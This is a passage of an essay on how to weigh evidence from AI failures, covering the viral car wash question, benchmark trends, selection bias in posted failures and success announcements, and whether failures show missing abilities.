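| Role and STAR | Sonnet 4.5 | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and the facts | Sonnet 4.5 | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, plus further background | Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 |
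| Role and STAR | Sonnet 4.6 | 100 of 100 |
| STAR inside the product's instructions, first user profile | Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 |
| STAR inside the product's instructions, second user profile | Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 20 |

So whether Sonnet 4.5 fails the car wash question depends on what else is in the prompt. Telling the model where the car was helped less than making it state the goal first. Under STAR, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in the 17 right answers, but had written about getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

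Jo's explanation is that the model builds each part of an answer on what it has already written, so it matters whether it states the goal before or after the recommendation. The product's long prompt included the instruction to "lead with specifics". In one reply from a separate manual test, the model opened with "walk", then wrote that the car had to be there, and finished by recommending driving. This is plausible, but the long prompt differed from the short one in dozens of ways, and Jo did not test those differences separately. The follow-up also didn't include a test of Sonnet 4.6 without any instructions, so we can't tell how much of its perfect score was due to STAR.

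Some of the smaller differences in the table mean little. The gap between 17 and 6 out of 20 is too large to put down to luck, but the five-percentage-point improvement that Jo credits to the further background is only one trial out of 20. The marking also needs care. Jo's first scoring program only looked for the words "walk" and "drive". Since most answers discussed both, it counted them as ambiguous and reported a success rate of zero in all conditions.

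Li and colleagues looked for the cause more directly. They took seven models whose internal numbers are public and, without letting the models write anything, compared the probabilities of the two possible answers at a distance *d*:

$$s(d) = \log P(\text{walk} \mid d) - \log P(\text{drive} \mid d)$$

A positive score means the model prefers walking. At 100 metres, six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 to 13.8. A score of 2.2 means "walk" is about nine times as probable as "drive".

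The team then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. For coffee, it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. For the car wash, distance shouldn't matter, so a model that based its answer on the need to bring the car would prefer driving at every distance, and its curve would be flat. None of the seven did this. Their car wash curves had nearly the same shape as their coffee curves, and simply sat lower:

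$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) - c$$

The constant *c* ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 across the models, so the goal had some effect on their answers. Mentioning a car wash made driving more likely, but short distances favoured walking more strongly. The six failing models switched to driving only at somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance. But its curve sloped like the others', and it got the right answer because it hardly favoured walking even for a coffee shop 10 metres away. It was right only once in ten runs of Wunderlich's test. The two tests differed in wording, distance and method, and Wunderlich's had the model write out its reasoning, so the results don't contradict each other. But either result alone would have given the wrong idea of how dependable the model is.

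### From one question to many like it

A failure rate on the car wash question covers only that question. To find out whether the failure is part of a wider pattern, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts about everyday choices and tested 14 models on them. When a hidden requirement applied, the models got 84.2% of the answers right on average. That average fell to 61.5% when the requirement was that some object had to be at the destination, as the car must be at the car wash. For the other four types of requirement, the averages ranged from 82% to 93%.

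So the viral question pointed to a real weakness, but it belonged to the type that models found hardest. Generalizing from it to all questions with a hidden requirement would greatly exaggerate how often models miss such requirements.

Right answers can also mislead. A model that notices that the car must come along will recommend driving, but so will a model that recommends driving whatever the errand. The likelihood ratio is about 1, so the right answer doesn't help distinguish these explanations. A second question does, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. Li and colleagues therefore wrote their 100 dilemmas in pairs, changing one fact to remove the requirement. In one pair, the object to be moved changes from a couch to a lamp.

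Ten models were tested on the pairs in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the requirement applied, but when there was no requirement, it answered as if there were one 18% of the time. The human raters did this 10% of the time. GPT-5.4 was right 92% of the time when the requirement applied, and answered as if it did 31% of the time when it didn't. All ten models scored better on the trick versions alone than on the pairs, where only DeepSeek V4 Pro did as well as the raters.

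The original weakness also remained. On the 16 dilemmas where an object had to be at the destination, only 47% of GPT-5.4's answers were right, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of them right. Some models may have seen the viral question during training, which would raise their scores. The paired versions partly correct for that, since a model that has only learned to answer "drive" will get the gift card question wrong.

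Models did much worse in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 of them on 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The requests contain distances, prices and other numbers that can prompt a model to start calculating. To pass, a model has to point out the problem without also producing a plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time, and eight of the 12 passed less than 30% of the time.

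These percentages don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept a request only if a strong model had failed it, and rewrote those that were too easy for the model. They say they built the set to expose weaknesses. They also kept up to five versions of each scenario, so the 1,145 requests may cover only about 230 different scenarios, and failures on versions of the same scenario are not independent.

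The set is more useful for comparing conditions within it. Models failed more often on requests that contained more numbers, which fits Li and colleagues' finding about distance. In many failures, the model had identified the problem but went ahead anyway. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked each model about the underlying fact on its own. The models answered correctly more than 90% of the time, so missing knowledge may not explain these failures.

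### Whether newer models do better

Most of these studies compare models at a single point in time, whereas a trend claim is about change from one model to the next. A single question is a poor measure of that change. In Wunderlich's test, GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. Google's small and older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite got ten out of ten, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro got four, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro got ten again. Judged by this question alone, OpenAI's models got worse, while Google's got worse and then recovered.

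Settings may explain part of this. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks asked a similar question through ordinary chat apps between March and May 2026 and got 89 answers, 34 of them wrong. GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 all failed with extended thinking switched off and succeeded with it on. Wunderlich used each provider's default settings, so GPT-5.2 may have scored zero because it wasn't thinking for long. With thinking off, four GPT models gave the same wrong answer word for word, which looks more like one failure repeated than four separate failures.

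Horrocks also reports changes over time. DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May. Mistral's older model had been right in two of its three modes, and its replacement was right in none. But Horrocks tried each set-up only once per round. The methodology page, *The Carwash Test*, defends this by saying that most people and programs use the first answer they get. That is a good reason to care about first answers, but a single one can't show how often they are wrong. If Horrocks had tested Kimi K2.5 twice, and it was right half the time as in Wunderlich's runs, the two results would have had a 50% chance of differing, which would have looked like an improvement or a decline in a model that had not changed.

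Wu and colleagues give a better comparison, since they ran older and newer models on the same requests. Claude Opus rose from 44.5% in version 4.6 to 54.8% in version 4.7, and GPT rose from 41.2% in version 5.4 to 45.5% in version 5.5. DeepSeek fell from 23.8% for R1 to 14.4% for the newer V4 Pro. The Claude and GPT versions came out only a month or two apart, which is too short a period to establish a trend.

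The longest record comes from SimpleBench, a benchmark that predates the car wash question. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions, and scores each model on its average over five runs. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, got 41.7%. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was in first place with 76.4%. Claude Fable reached 81.9% by June 2026, and Tabbit reports that by September, Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%.

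The human average on these questions is 83.7%, so the best models now score slightly higher than people. I would not make much of that three-point lead, because the human average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, and the lead is within the margin of error. The rise in model scores from 42% to 87% is far too large to be explained by the margin of error, but it may overstate the general improvement a little. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, a short guide to the benchmark, reports that the questions were meant to be hard for the models of the time, and later models may have different weaknesses.

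On SimpleBench, a fixed set of questions that people find easy, the failure rate of leading models fell by about three-quarters in two years. Fable 5.1 still has a failure rate of 13%, the equivalent of at least 26 wrong answers, so a critic could post a new failure every week for six months. SimpleBench doesn't show whether the newest models can answer the car wash question, and the car wash studies stop at models from the first half of 2026.

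## Which failures are found, published and repeated

A randomly sampled failure can be strong evidence, but people rarely come across failures at random. Someone looks for failures and picks one to post, and other people choose whether to repeat it, sometimes years later. Companies are similarly selective about which successes they announce.

### Searching for a failure

Suppose a critic tries 200 prompts on a model and posts one that it got wrong. If the model is right 95% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or 99.996%. If it is right 60% of the time, a failure is even closer to certain. The post may be accurate, but it doesn't help a reader decide between 95% and 60%, because the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1. A failure on a single random question would favor 60% by 8 to 1.

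The critic does know something that would help, which is how long the search took. If a model has a failure rate of *p* and the critic draws prompts at random, it takes 1/*p* prompts on average to reach the first failure. That is 20 prompts for the better model and 2.5 for the worse one. When the first failure comes on prompt *n*, the likelihood ratio in favour of the worse model is

$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.60^{\,n-1}}{0.05 \times 0.95^{\,n-1}} = 8 \times \left(\frac{0.60}{0.95}\right)^{n-1}$$

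Each right answer before the failure cuts this ratio by more than a third.

| First failure on prompt | Which figure it favours | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 8 to 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 3 to 1 |
| 5 | 60% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 6 | 95% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 95% | 8 to 1 |
| 20 | 95% | 770 to 1 |

This is why critics have a better argument when they say that failures turn up within minutes than when they only show a failure. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus gives an example from 2022. GPT-3 had started scoring higher on a couple of benchmarks when users added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, and Marcus asked Ernest Davis, a regular collaborator, to take a look. Davis wrote back within minutes, having got a ridiculous answer on the first try. He had asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and the answer was nine months, on the grounds that a new cow takes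 that long to be born.

That sounds like the top row of the table, but the pair had used the example before, so Davis had reason to expect it to work. The example usefully showed that the new phrase had not fixed a familiar problem, but it was not chosen at random.

Even failures found quickly can be selectively reported. If 1,000 people each ask one question of a model that answers 95% of questions correctly, about 50 can truthfully post that it failed on their first try, and the other 950 have no failure to post. Davis's reply was better evidence than such a post because Marcus asked for it before either of them knew the result.

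Experienced critics choose prompts using what they have learned about how models fail. The time they need to find a failure therefore reflects how often a model fails on that kind of prompt, which will usually be more often than it fails in general. That is still a useful measurement if the same people repeat it on each new model. Before GPT-4 was released, Marcus conceded that it might produce "fewer absolute howlers per attempt" than GPT-3. If the same two critics counted howlers per attempt for each new model, their counts would form a trend line.

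Marcus and Davis also published all of the roughly 150 examples they had tried on GPT-3 in 2020, and all 14 they had tried on DALL-E 2, an image generator. Most people who post failures don't publish everything they tried. Marcus and Davis tried so few because OpenAI had not given them access and they relied on favours from people who had it. Marcus admitted that this could give them only "a pretty good hunch". But a failure is stronger evidence that a model is unreliable when fewer prompts were tried. With 14 random prompts, a model that is right 95% of the time has a 51% chance of failing at least once, compared with 99.9% for a model that is right 60% of the time.

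Viral screenshots of AI failures are picked from a very large number of answers, because millions of people use the popular models. If they ask a model a million questions in a day and it gets only one in 10,000 wrong, it will still give about 100 wrong answers that day, and one of them may be funny enough to be shared widely.

### Old failures cited against new models

Researchers also repeat reports of old failures. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that academic papers were making language models look much weaker than they were. He called this underclaiming, the opposite of hype. The evidence predates ChatGPT, but it shows in detail how researchers can keep citing a failure after the model that produced it has been superseded.

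Bowman's main example began in 2017, when Jia and Liang published an algorithm that added misleading text to the passages in a reading test. The additions fooled many leading systems but not people. Other papers kept citing this result as a fact about current systems, although newer models did much better on the same passages. Bowman compared scores out of 100 on the original test and on two altered versions.

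| Model | Year | Original test | Altered test 1 | Altered test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Errors on the altered tests fell by about half in two years, yet an award-winning 2020 paper still used the 2017 result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". The claim was partly right, since even XLNet lost 12 to 20 points when the misleading text was present. But ReasoNet had lost 31 to 42 points, so the weakness was shrinking.

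Bowman also checked how old models were by the time papers about their weaknesses came out. Of ten randomly chosen papers at a 2021 conference, five studied only BERT, and none studied a model released after the summer of 2019. The median delay between a model's release and the paper was nearly three years, and at another conference late that year it was two years. These samples are small, but both delays are long for such a fast-moving field. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have tested with much the same code, scored 96%.

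Some of this delay is justified, because careful analysis takes time and researchers often want to confirm earlier findings on the same model before they go further. But readers go wrong when they compare the latest successes with failures from years earlier and assume that both describe the same systems. On SimpleBench, for example, anyone who took the 2024 failure rate as current in September 2026 would have overstated the best models' failure rate more than fourfold.

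Testers can be much quicker than this, as Wunderlich was with the car wash question, but failures can also go out of date much faster now. Anthropic reported Claude's failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November, so by then anyone who cited the failure as a limit of AI was out of date.

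Successes usually carry over to later models more often than failures do. Bowman's explanation was that developers try to fix a model's failures but are likely to make sure the next model can still do what the last one did. So a success from 2024 is generally better evidence about a 2026 model than a failure from 2024. There are exceptions, such as GPT-5's immediate successors, which did worse than GPT-5 on the car wash question.

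Bowman thought that researchers underclaimed because they were reacting against hype. One reply is that they instead needed a problem for their new method to solve, and citing an old failure was an easy way to supply one. Some of Bowman's examples fit this explanation better. One paper cited an argument that models cannot learn meaning from text alone, then used it to motivate a new technique for training them on text alone. It would be strange for a paper meant to dampen expectations to advertise an improved language model. Other cases may be carelessness, as when someone writing a survey article repeats an old description of a result without checking whether it still holds.

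If that reply is right, underclaiming will continue after the hype fades. Underclaiming can also exaggerate progress, because understating an old model's abilities makes the new model look like a bigger improvement.

### Tests built from a model's own errors

Some researchers collect failures on purpose. They have people write questions while a model answers them, usually with some reward for fooling the model, and they build a test from the questions it got wrong. The model scores zero on this test by construction, whether it fails 40% of ordinary questions or one in a thousand, so the score doesn't measure how often it fails on ordinary questions.

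Bowman added that similar models will also do badly, however good they are. For example, models X, Y and Z might each get 9,500 of the same 10,000 questions right. Y shares 400 of X's 500 errors because the two learned from similar data, while Z shares only 25. On a test made up of the questions X got wrong, X gets 0%, Y gets 20% and Z gets 95%. Someone who saw only these scores would think Z was far ahead, though all three models did equally well on the full set.

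The same procedure would make a person look incompetent. In many language tasks, careful people disagree about matters of judgment, and the answer key gives the majority's answer. A careful person would score zero on a test made up only of the questions on which they disagreed with the majority.

Bowman found papers that quoted scores on such tests without mentioning how researchers had built the tests. One of these papers concluded that language models ignore negation. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) complained that these tests guarantee poor scores and obscure the abilities people want to measure. They were just as critical of standard benchmarks, on which unreliable systems scored so highly that better ones had little room to show improvement.

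Tests of this kind are still good for finding weaknesses that developers can study or fix. To show that a model does badly on negation, a critic would need a different test, with negation questions chosen without regard to whether a model had failed them.

### Retesting only the failures

Selection can also make AI look better than it is. Alexander tested a newer version of GPT-3 on prompts that the old version had got wrong. Davis objected that this could not reveal any prompts that the old version had got right and the newer one got wrong.

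Retesting only the questions a model failed can make it look improved when it hasn't changed. For example, a model might answer 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin and get 50 right. A year later, someone puts the 50 failed questions to what they think is a new version, but it is the same model. It gets about 25 of them right, so the developers seem to have fixed half of its failures. On the 50 questions it first got right, it would now get about 25 wrong, so its score on all 100 would still be about 50%.

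Real models are less random than this, but most have some questions that they get right only on some runs. If *q* is a model's chance of getting a particular question right, the share of its failures that it will seem to fix without changing at all is, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[\,q(1-q)\,]}{\mathrm{E}[\,1-q\,]}$$

The fraction is the prediction variance (the part due to randomness in the answers) divided by the failure rate. For the coin-tossing model this is 0.25/0.5, or half. For a model that always gives the same answers it is zero, so if a failure were fixed, that would be a sign of real change.

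Davis also made the fairer comparison, using the full set of questions from 2020. The newer GPT-3 gave fewer absurd answers and correctly answered some questions the earlier version had failed, but it did worse on some of the others. Marcus called the difference "far more modest than one might have expected", but accepted that the chance of a right answer on any given example had risen between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

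Keeping a model's right answers as well as its wrong ones lets people count changes in both directions. Suppose that on a 100-question test, a new model correctly answers 25 questions the old model got wrong. If it also misses 25 that the old model got right, its score is unchanged. If it misses only five of those, its score is 20 percentage points higher. Someone who saved only the old model's wrong answers can't tell these cases apart.

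### Selected successes

Companies have the opposite incentive from critics, and they control more of the evidence. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented "a selection of ten results" on long-standing open problems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. If it tried 100 problems at that price and solved only these ten, each solution cost about $20,000.

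Leaving out the failed attempts is less misleading here than leaving out the successes is when someone posts a silly mistake. Any model, good or bad, will get some easy question wrong if people ask it enough of them, but a bad model could work on hard open problems for years without producing a valid proof. So the ten proofs are strong evidence that OpenAI's model can solve problems of this kind, however many it tried, though they don't show how often it succeeds.

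OpenAI disclosed more with its next release, on 6 October. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), it contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, from a model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. The next day, Marcus objected in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that "We know nothing about the failure rate".

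That was an exaggeration. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* lists statistics on the number of attempted problems among the details in the release. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) used them in *On mass-produced math* to put the success rate at 372 out of 4,000, or 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems it tried. These figures are remarkable for open research problems, but the model still failed to solve more than nine in ten.

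Marcus was right, though, that important details were missing. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI's earlier announcement gave a success rate of 45%. If both figures described the same kind of problem, the success rate would seem to have collapsed, but a different choice of problems could explain the drop equally well. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. Its figure for computing power, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, is an average for the results it published. If the model spent just as long on each problem it failed to solve, it needed about 32 hours for each of the 372 successes, including the time spent on failures.

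Outsiders couldn't look for the model's failures because OpenAI had not released it. Marcus had faced the same problem in 2020, when OpenAI told him and Davis that they would get priority access to GPT-3, but they heard nothing more. GPT-3 did not open to everyone until about 18 months after its announcement. Critics will find fewer of a model's failures while the company decides who can test it.

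Results are easier to interpret when the list of problems is fixed and failures are counted. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes one such test, the June 2026 second round of First Proof, which tests AI on research-level mathematics. The best model solved six or seven of the ten problems. With so few problems, its true success rate on similar ones could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%, but readers do know about the three or four failures.

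Even with full disclosure, the choice of problems can mislead. Suppose there are 50 famous open problems and a model has an independent 5% chance of solving each. It has a 92% chance of solving at least one. A model with a 50% chance at each is practically certain to solve one, so knowing that AI has solved a famous problem barely helps to distinguish between the two models. But if people name one problem beforehand, the chances of solving it are 5% and 50%, so the stronger model is 10 times as likely to solve it.

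Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign for three decades. This answers the worry that the problem was chosen afterwards, but it doesn't deal with repeated attempts at the same problem. Claude's earlier attempt failed but led to a publishable result on a similar question. If Claude had found nothing, the public might never have heard about the attempt. A few unreported failures would hardly matter in judging whether AI can produce a proof this hard, but they would matter to anyone estimating how soon the next great problem will be solved.

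### How publishing a failure spoils the test

Once a failure becomes famous, it is less useful for testing later models. In *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge*, IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky makes this point about the car wash question and another viral question, in which someone complains that an upside-down cup is sealed at the top and open at the bottom. She says that people who try these questions at home will find they no longer cause failures, because they have been on Reddit and "It's been learned".

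Users can't bring this about by correcting a chatbot in conversation because, as Danilevsky explains, the model itself changes only when its developers train it again. But developers train new models on text from the internet, which by then may include the question, jokes about it and explanations of the right answer. They can also deliberately add an example to the training data. Marcus raised this possibility in 2022 and noted that outsiders can't check because companies keep the data secret.

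When a later model gets a famous question right, it may have gained the ability, or the answer may simply have been in its training data. Suppose a model with the ability always answers correctly, and a model that has only been trained on text about the question does so 80% of the time. A right answer then favours real improvement by only 1.25 to 1. A wrong answer is more informative, because the model failed even though the solution may have been in its training data.

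Danilevsky's rule has exceptions, since chat apps were still giving Horrocks wrong answers to a similar question in the months after the car wash question went viral. A better way to check for memorized answers is to write new questions that require the same reasoning but have different details. If a model gets the famous question right but keeps failing the new ones, it has probably learned the answer without learning the reasoning behind it.

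Critics could avoid this by keeping their prompts secret, but then nobody could check their claims. One compromise is for the critic to write all the questions at the same time and split them at random into two similar batches. The critic then publishes the first batch with its results and saves the second for the next model.

### What to report

Most of these biases would be much easier to correct if people reported more about their tests. In September 2026, after more than 600 people replied to its survey, an advisory group of mathematicians called AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group asked AI companies to report the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result. It also asked companies that release many results together to explain how they chose the problems and how many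 others of comparable difficulty their models tried and failed to solve.

OpenAI consulted the group before its October release and published the number of problems, but it called the model only "an internal frontier model". According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the group had also made the more basic request that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, but OpenAI continued and defended its decision.

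Bowman had proposed a similar rule, that people who report failures should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it was much less capable than the best models of the time, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one.

The most useful thing to add to an ordinary screenshot of a failure is the number of attempts, counting both different prompts and repeats of the same one. Without it, a reader can't tell a failure that took two tries from one that took 200. The exact model version and the date show whether the failure is still current and let other people repeat the test while the model is available. Later testers who have the full set of prompts, including those the model answered correctly, can look for declines as well as improvements.

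A critic could estimate how often a model fails without a laboratory. They could write 40 questions, put each to a named model once, and post all 40 answers with the date. If 12 are wrong, readers can estimate that the model fails on about 30% of questions of that kind, even if people would normally share only one of the 12 failures.

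## Whether a failure shows a missing ability

Posting every answer lets readers estimate a failure rate, but many critics want to show that the model lacks an ability altogether. When GPT-3 answered that a dead cow would be alive again in nine months, a critic could conclude that nothing inside it represents death. Its good answers would then be weaker evidence of understanding than they seem, and a single failure could outweigh many successes.

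### The argument step by step

1. The system fails a trivial task.
2. Anything with a model of the world (an internal representation of how things are and how they change) would pass it.
3. So the system has no model of the world.
4. So its high scores come from something else, such as memorized answers or superficial patterns.
5. That something else won't carry over to new kinds of task, so rising scores say little about what future systems will do.

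Step 3 follows from the first two steps, and step 4 follows from step 3, since a system can't use a model of the world that it doesn't have. Step 5 needs separate support, because a pocket calculator can add up any bill without any concept of money.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which is false of people. In Wunderlich's survey, 28.5% of people chose to walk to the car wash, and nobody thinks that more than a quarter of people have no model of the world. So step 2 has to become "would probably pass it", which makes the failure evidence rather than proof. Even if everyone without a model of the world chose to walk, that answer would favour "no model of the world" by only 1/0.285, or 3.5 to 1. For the trained raters, who erred 3.5% of the time on similar questions, the same calculation gives 29 to 1. For machines, the corresponding error rate is unknown, because measuring it would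 take a machine that everyone already agreed had a model of the world.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe this weaker form of the argument, which they call the robustness strategy. Its conclusion is only that we should become less confident that the system has the ability. They compare the system to a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests set by other instructors. The tutor would wonder whether the student had cheated or memorized reused questions. But that student failed whole tests, and the tutor would hardly suspect cheating over one wrong sum.

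### Rebutting and undercutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways of attacking a conclusion. Suppose a kitchen scale reads 500 grams for a bowl of flour. Someone who weighs the flour on an accurate scale and gets 400 grams rebuts the conclusion that it weighs 500 by showing that it is false. Someone who discovers that the first scale reads 500 whatever is on it undercuts the conclusion by showing that the reading is no reason to believe it, although the flour may still weigh 500 grams.

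A trivial failure can weaken the inference from benchmark scores to ability, though it can't rebut a claim about the scores themselves. If a model gets 90% on a physics test and then can't say which way a dropped cup will fall, it is reasonable to wonder whether the test measures an understanding of physics. This doubt is serious because people care about scores mainly for what they indicate about ability.

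Showing that one score is inflated still isn't enough to refute a trend. Suppose a model scored 40% two years ago, with 20 of those points coming from shortcuts, and its successor scores 80%. If shortcuts still supply 20 points, the points from other sources have risen from 20 to 60, the same 40-point gain as in the overall scores. The whole rise would be an illusion only if shortcuts now supplied 60 points. A foolish answer from the new model may show that it uses shortcuts, but not whether it relies on them more than the old one did.

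### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker says. Someone who gets lost halfway through a long sentence still knows the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between humans and machines in 2020.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions. They leave knowledge out of the definition so that it doesn't assume a humanlike mind. Performance can overstate or understate competence, as when a student passes by cheating or fails because of nerves. Researchers readily suspect that a language model has succeeded without competence, but Millière and Rathkopf think they neglect the possibility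 that a competent model has failed. They describe three things that can cause such a failure.

A model that has an ability can still fail a test of it if the task makes an extra demand. To find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar, a tester can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better, or compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. Models often do better with the second method, because the first also requires them to make explicit judgments about grammar.

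A model can also fail because it is given too little computation. The model Huginn-0125 had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and needed larger jars because "the ___ were too big". After a few internal steps it rated "jars" more likely, but after more steps it rated "glow sticks" more likely, which is correct. A tester who allowed only a few steps would have recorded a failure of common sense.

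The third is interference. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic (where 9 plus 5 makes 2) learned a general method but kept making mistakes for a while because answers they had memorized interfered with the method.

Unequal conditions can also make models look worse than people. In one comparison, people handled sentences with nested clauses better than language models did, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few worked examples, the models did as well as people or better.

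### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

For a time, the best-known trivial failure was miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Models often said there were two instead of three. Grzankowski and colleagues give the usual explanation that the software may split the word into the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" before the model processes it. The model receives a number for each token, not the letters. They compare this to a limitation of perception, a bit like that of someone who is asked how many r's a word has in print but has only heard it spoken.

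Tokenization doesn't completely excuse the mistake. Models can usually spell the word if asked, so they have some information about its letters, and a critic can fairly ask why they didn't use it. But if tokenization is the cause, a model should do much better when someone types the word with spaces between the letters, because each letter will then normally get its own token. If it still miscounts, the problem is partly in the counting, which Millière and Rathkopf say models do unreliably without tools. In either case, the mistake is evidence about how the model handles letters or counting, and very little evidence about whether it knows what a strawberry is.

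### When the excuse is fair

Critics can reply that the distinction could excuse any failure. If every success shows ability and every failure is due to bad conditions, no result could count against a model. The phrase "ideal conditions" is also vague enough to include a prompt that contains the answer.

The excuse therefore needs evidence beyond the failure it is supposed to explain. Millière and Rathkopf require that the extra demand actually lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. Their example is a dispute over puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Models did well on these until researchers scrambled the order of the alphabet. One side concluded that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. The other replied that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models do badly. Counting is separate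 from analogy, so the reply meets the second requirement. A tester could check the first by letting the model run a short program to do the counting. If the model still failed, difficulty with counting would not explain the failure.

Researchers can also test for an ability without relying on the model's answers. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating the probabilities that a model assigns to sentences as its competence, and its answers to prompts as its performance. These probabilities can support the conclusion that the ability is missing. When Li and colleagues looked at the probabilities behind the car wash answers, most of the models did give a higher probability to walking, the wrong answer.

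People who excuse human mistakes as slips should be willing to do the same for machines. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against expecting near-perfect accuracy from models while making this allowance for humans, a bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation". Evaluators can correct for it by excusing some of the models' errors or by counting the humans' errors too, but they have to test both under matching conditions.

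### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which makes a much better argument for a missing ability than any screenshot. They gave models four puzzles that could be enlarged one step at a time and recorded where the models stopped succeeding.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks from one peg to another, using a third, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
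| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on puzzles of increasing size. Each model made 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and neither solved any of the large ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but began to fail with eight, and it couldn't solve River Crossing with three pairs.

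Two other results looked even worse for the models. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The models also failed at about the same point when the prompt included the solution method and they only had to follow it.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They acknowledged that their puzzles were a narrow slice of reasoning, but they measured failure rates over a range of sizes, which avoids most of the problems with relying on a single failure. Their argument still jumps from steps 1 and 2 to step 3, with "generalizable reasoning" in place of a model of the world.

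### Long answers and impossible crossings

The number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles with each disk, from 255 for eight disks to 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, Lawsen (2025) estimates that each move takes about ten tokens. At that rate, twelve disks is the tallest tower whose full list of moves fits into 64,000 tokens. The first version of the Apple paper included taller towers and counted the models as having failed them.

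Models also cut long answers short even when there was room to finish them. From nine disks upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that listing every move took too many tokens, describe the correct method, and then give a wrong list without working it out. Lawsen quotes another reply that broke off with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This is a mundane explanation for why the models wrote less on the largest puzzles. A program that checks only the final list gives a zero both to a model that can't find the moves and to one that can find them but doesn't write them all out.

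River Crossing had a worse problem, because the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The models still got a score of zero on those versions.

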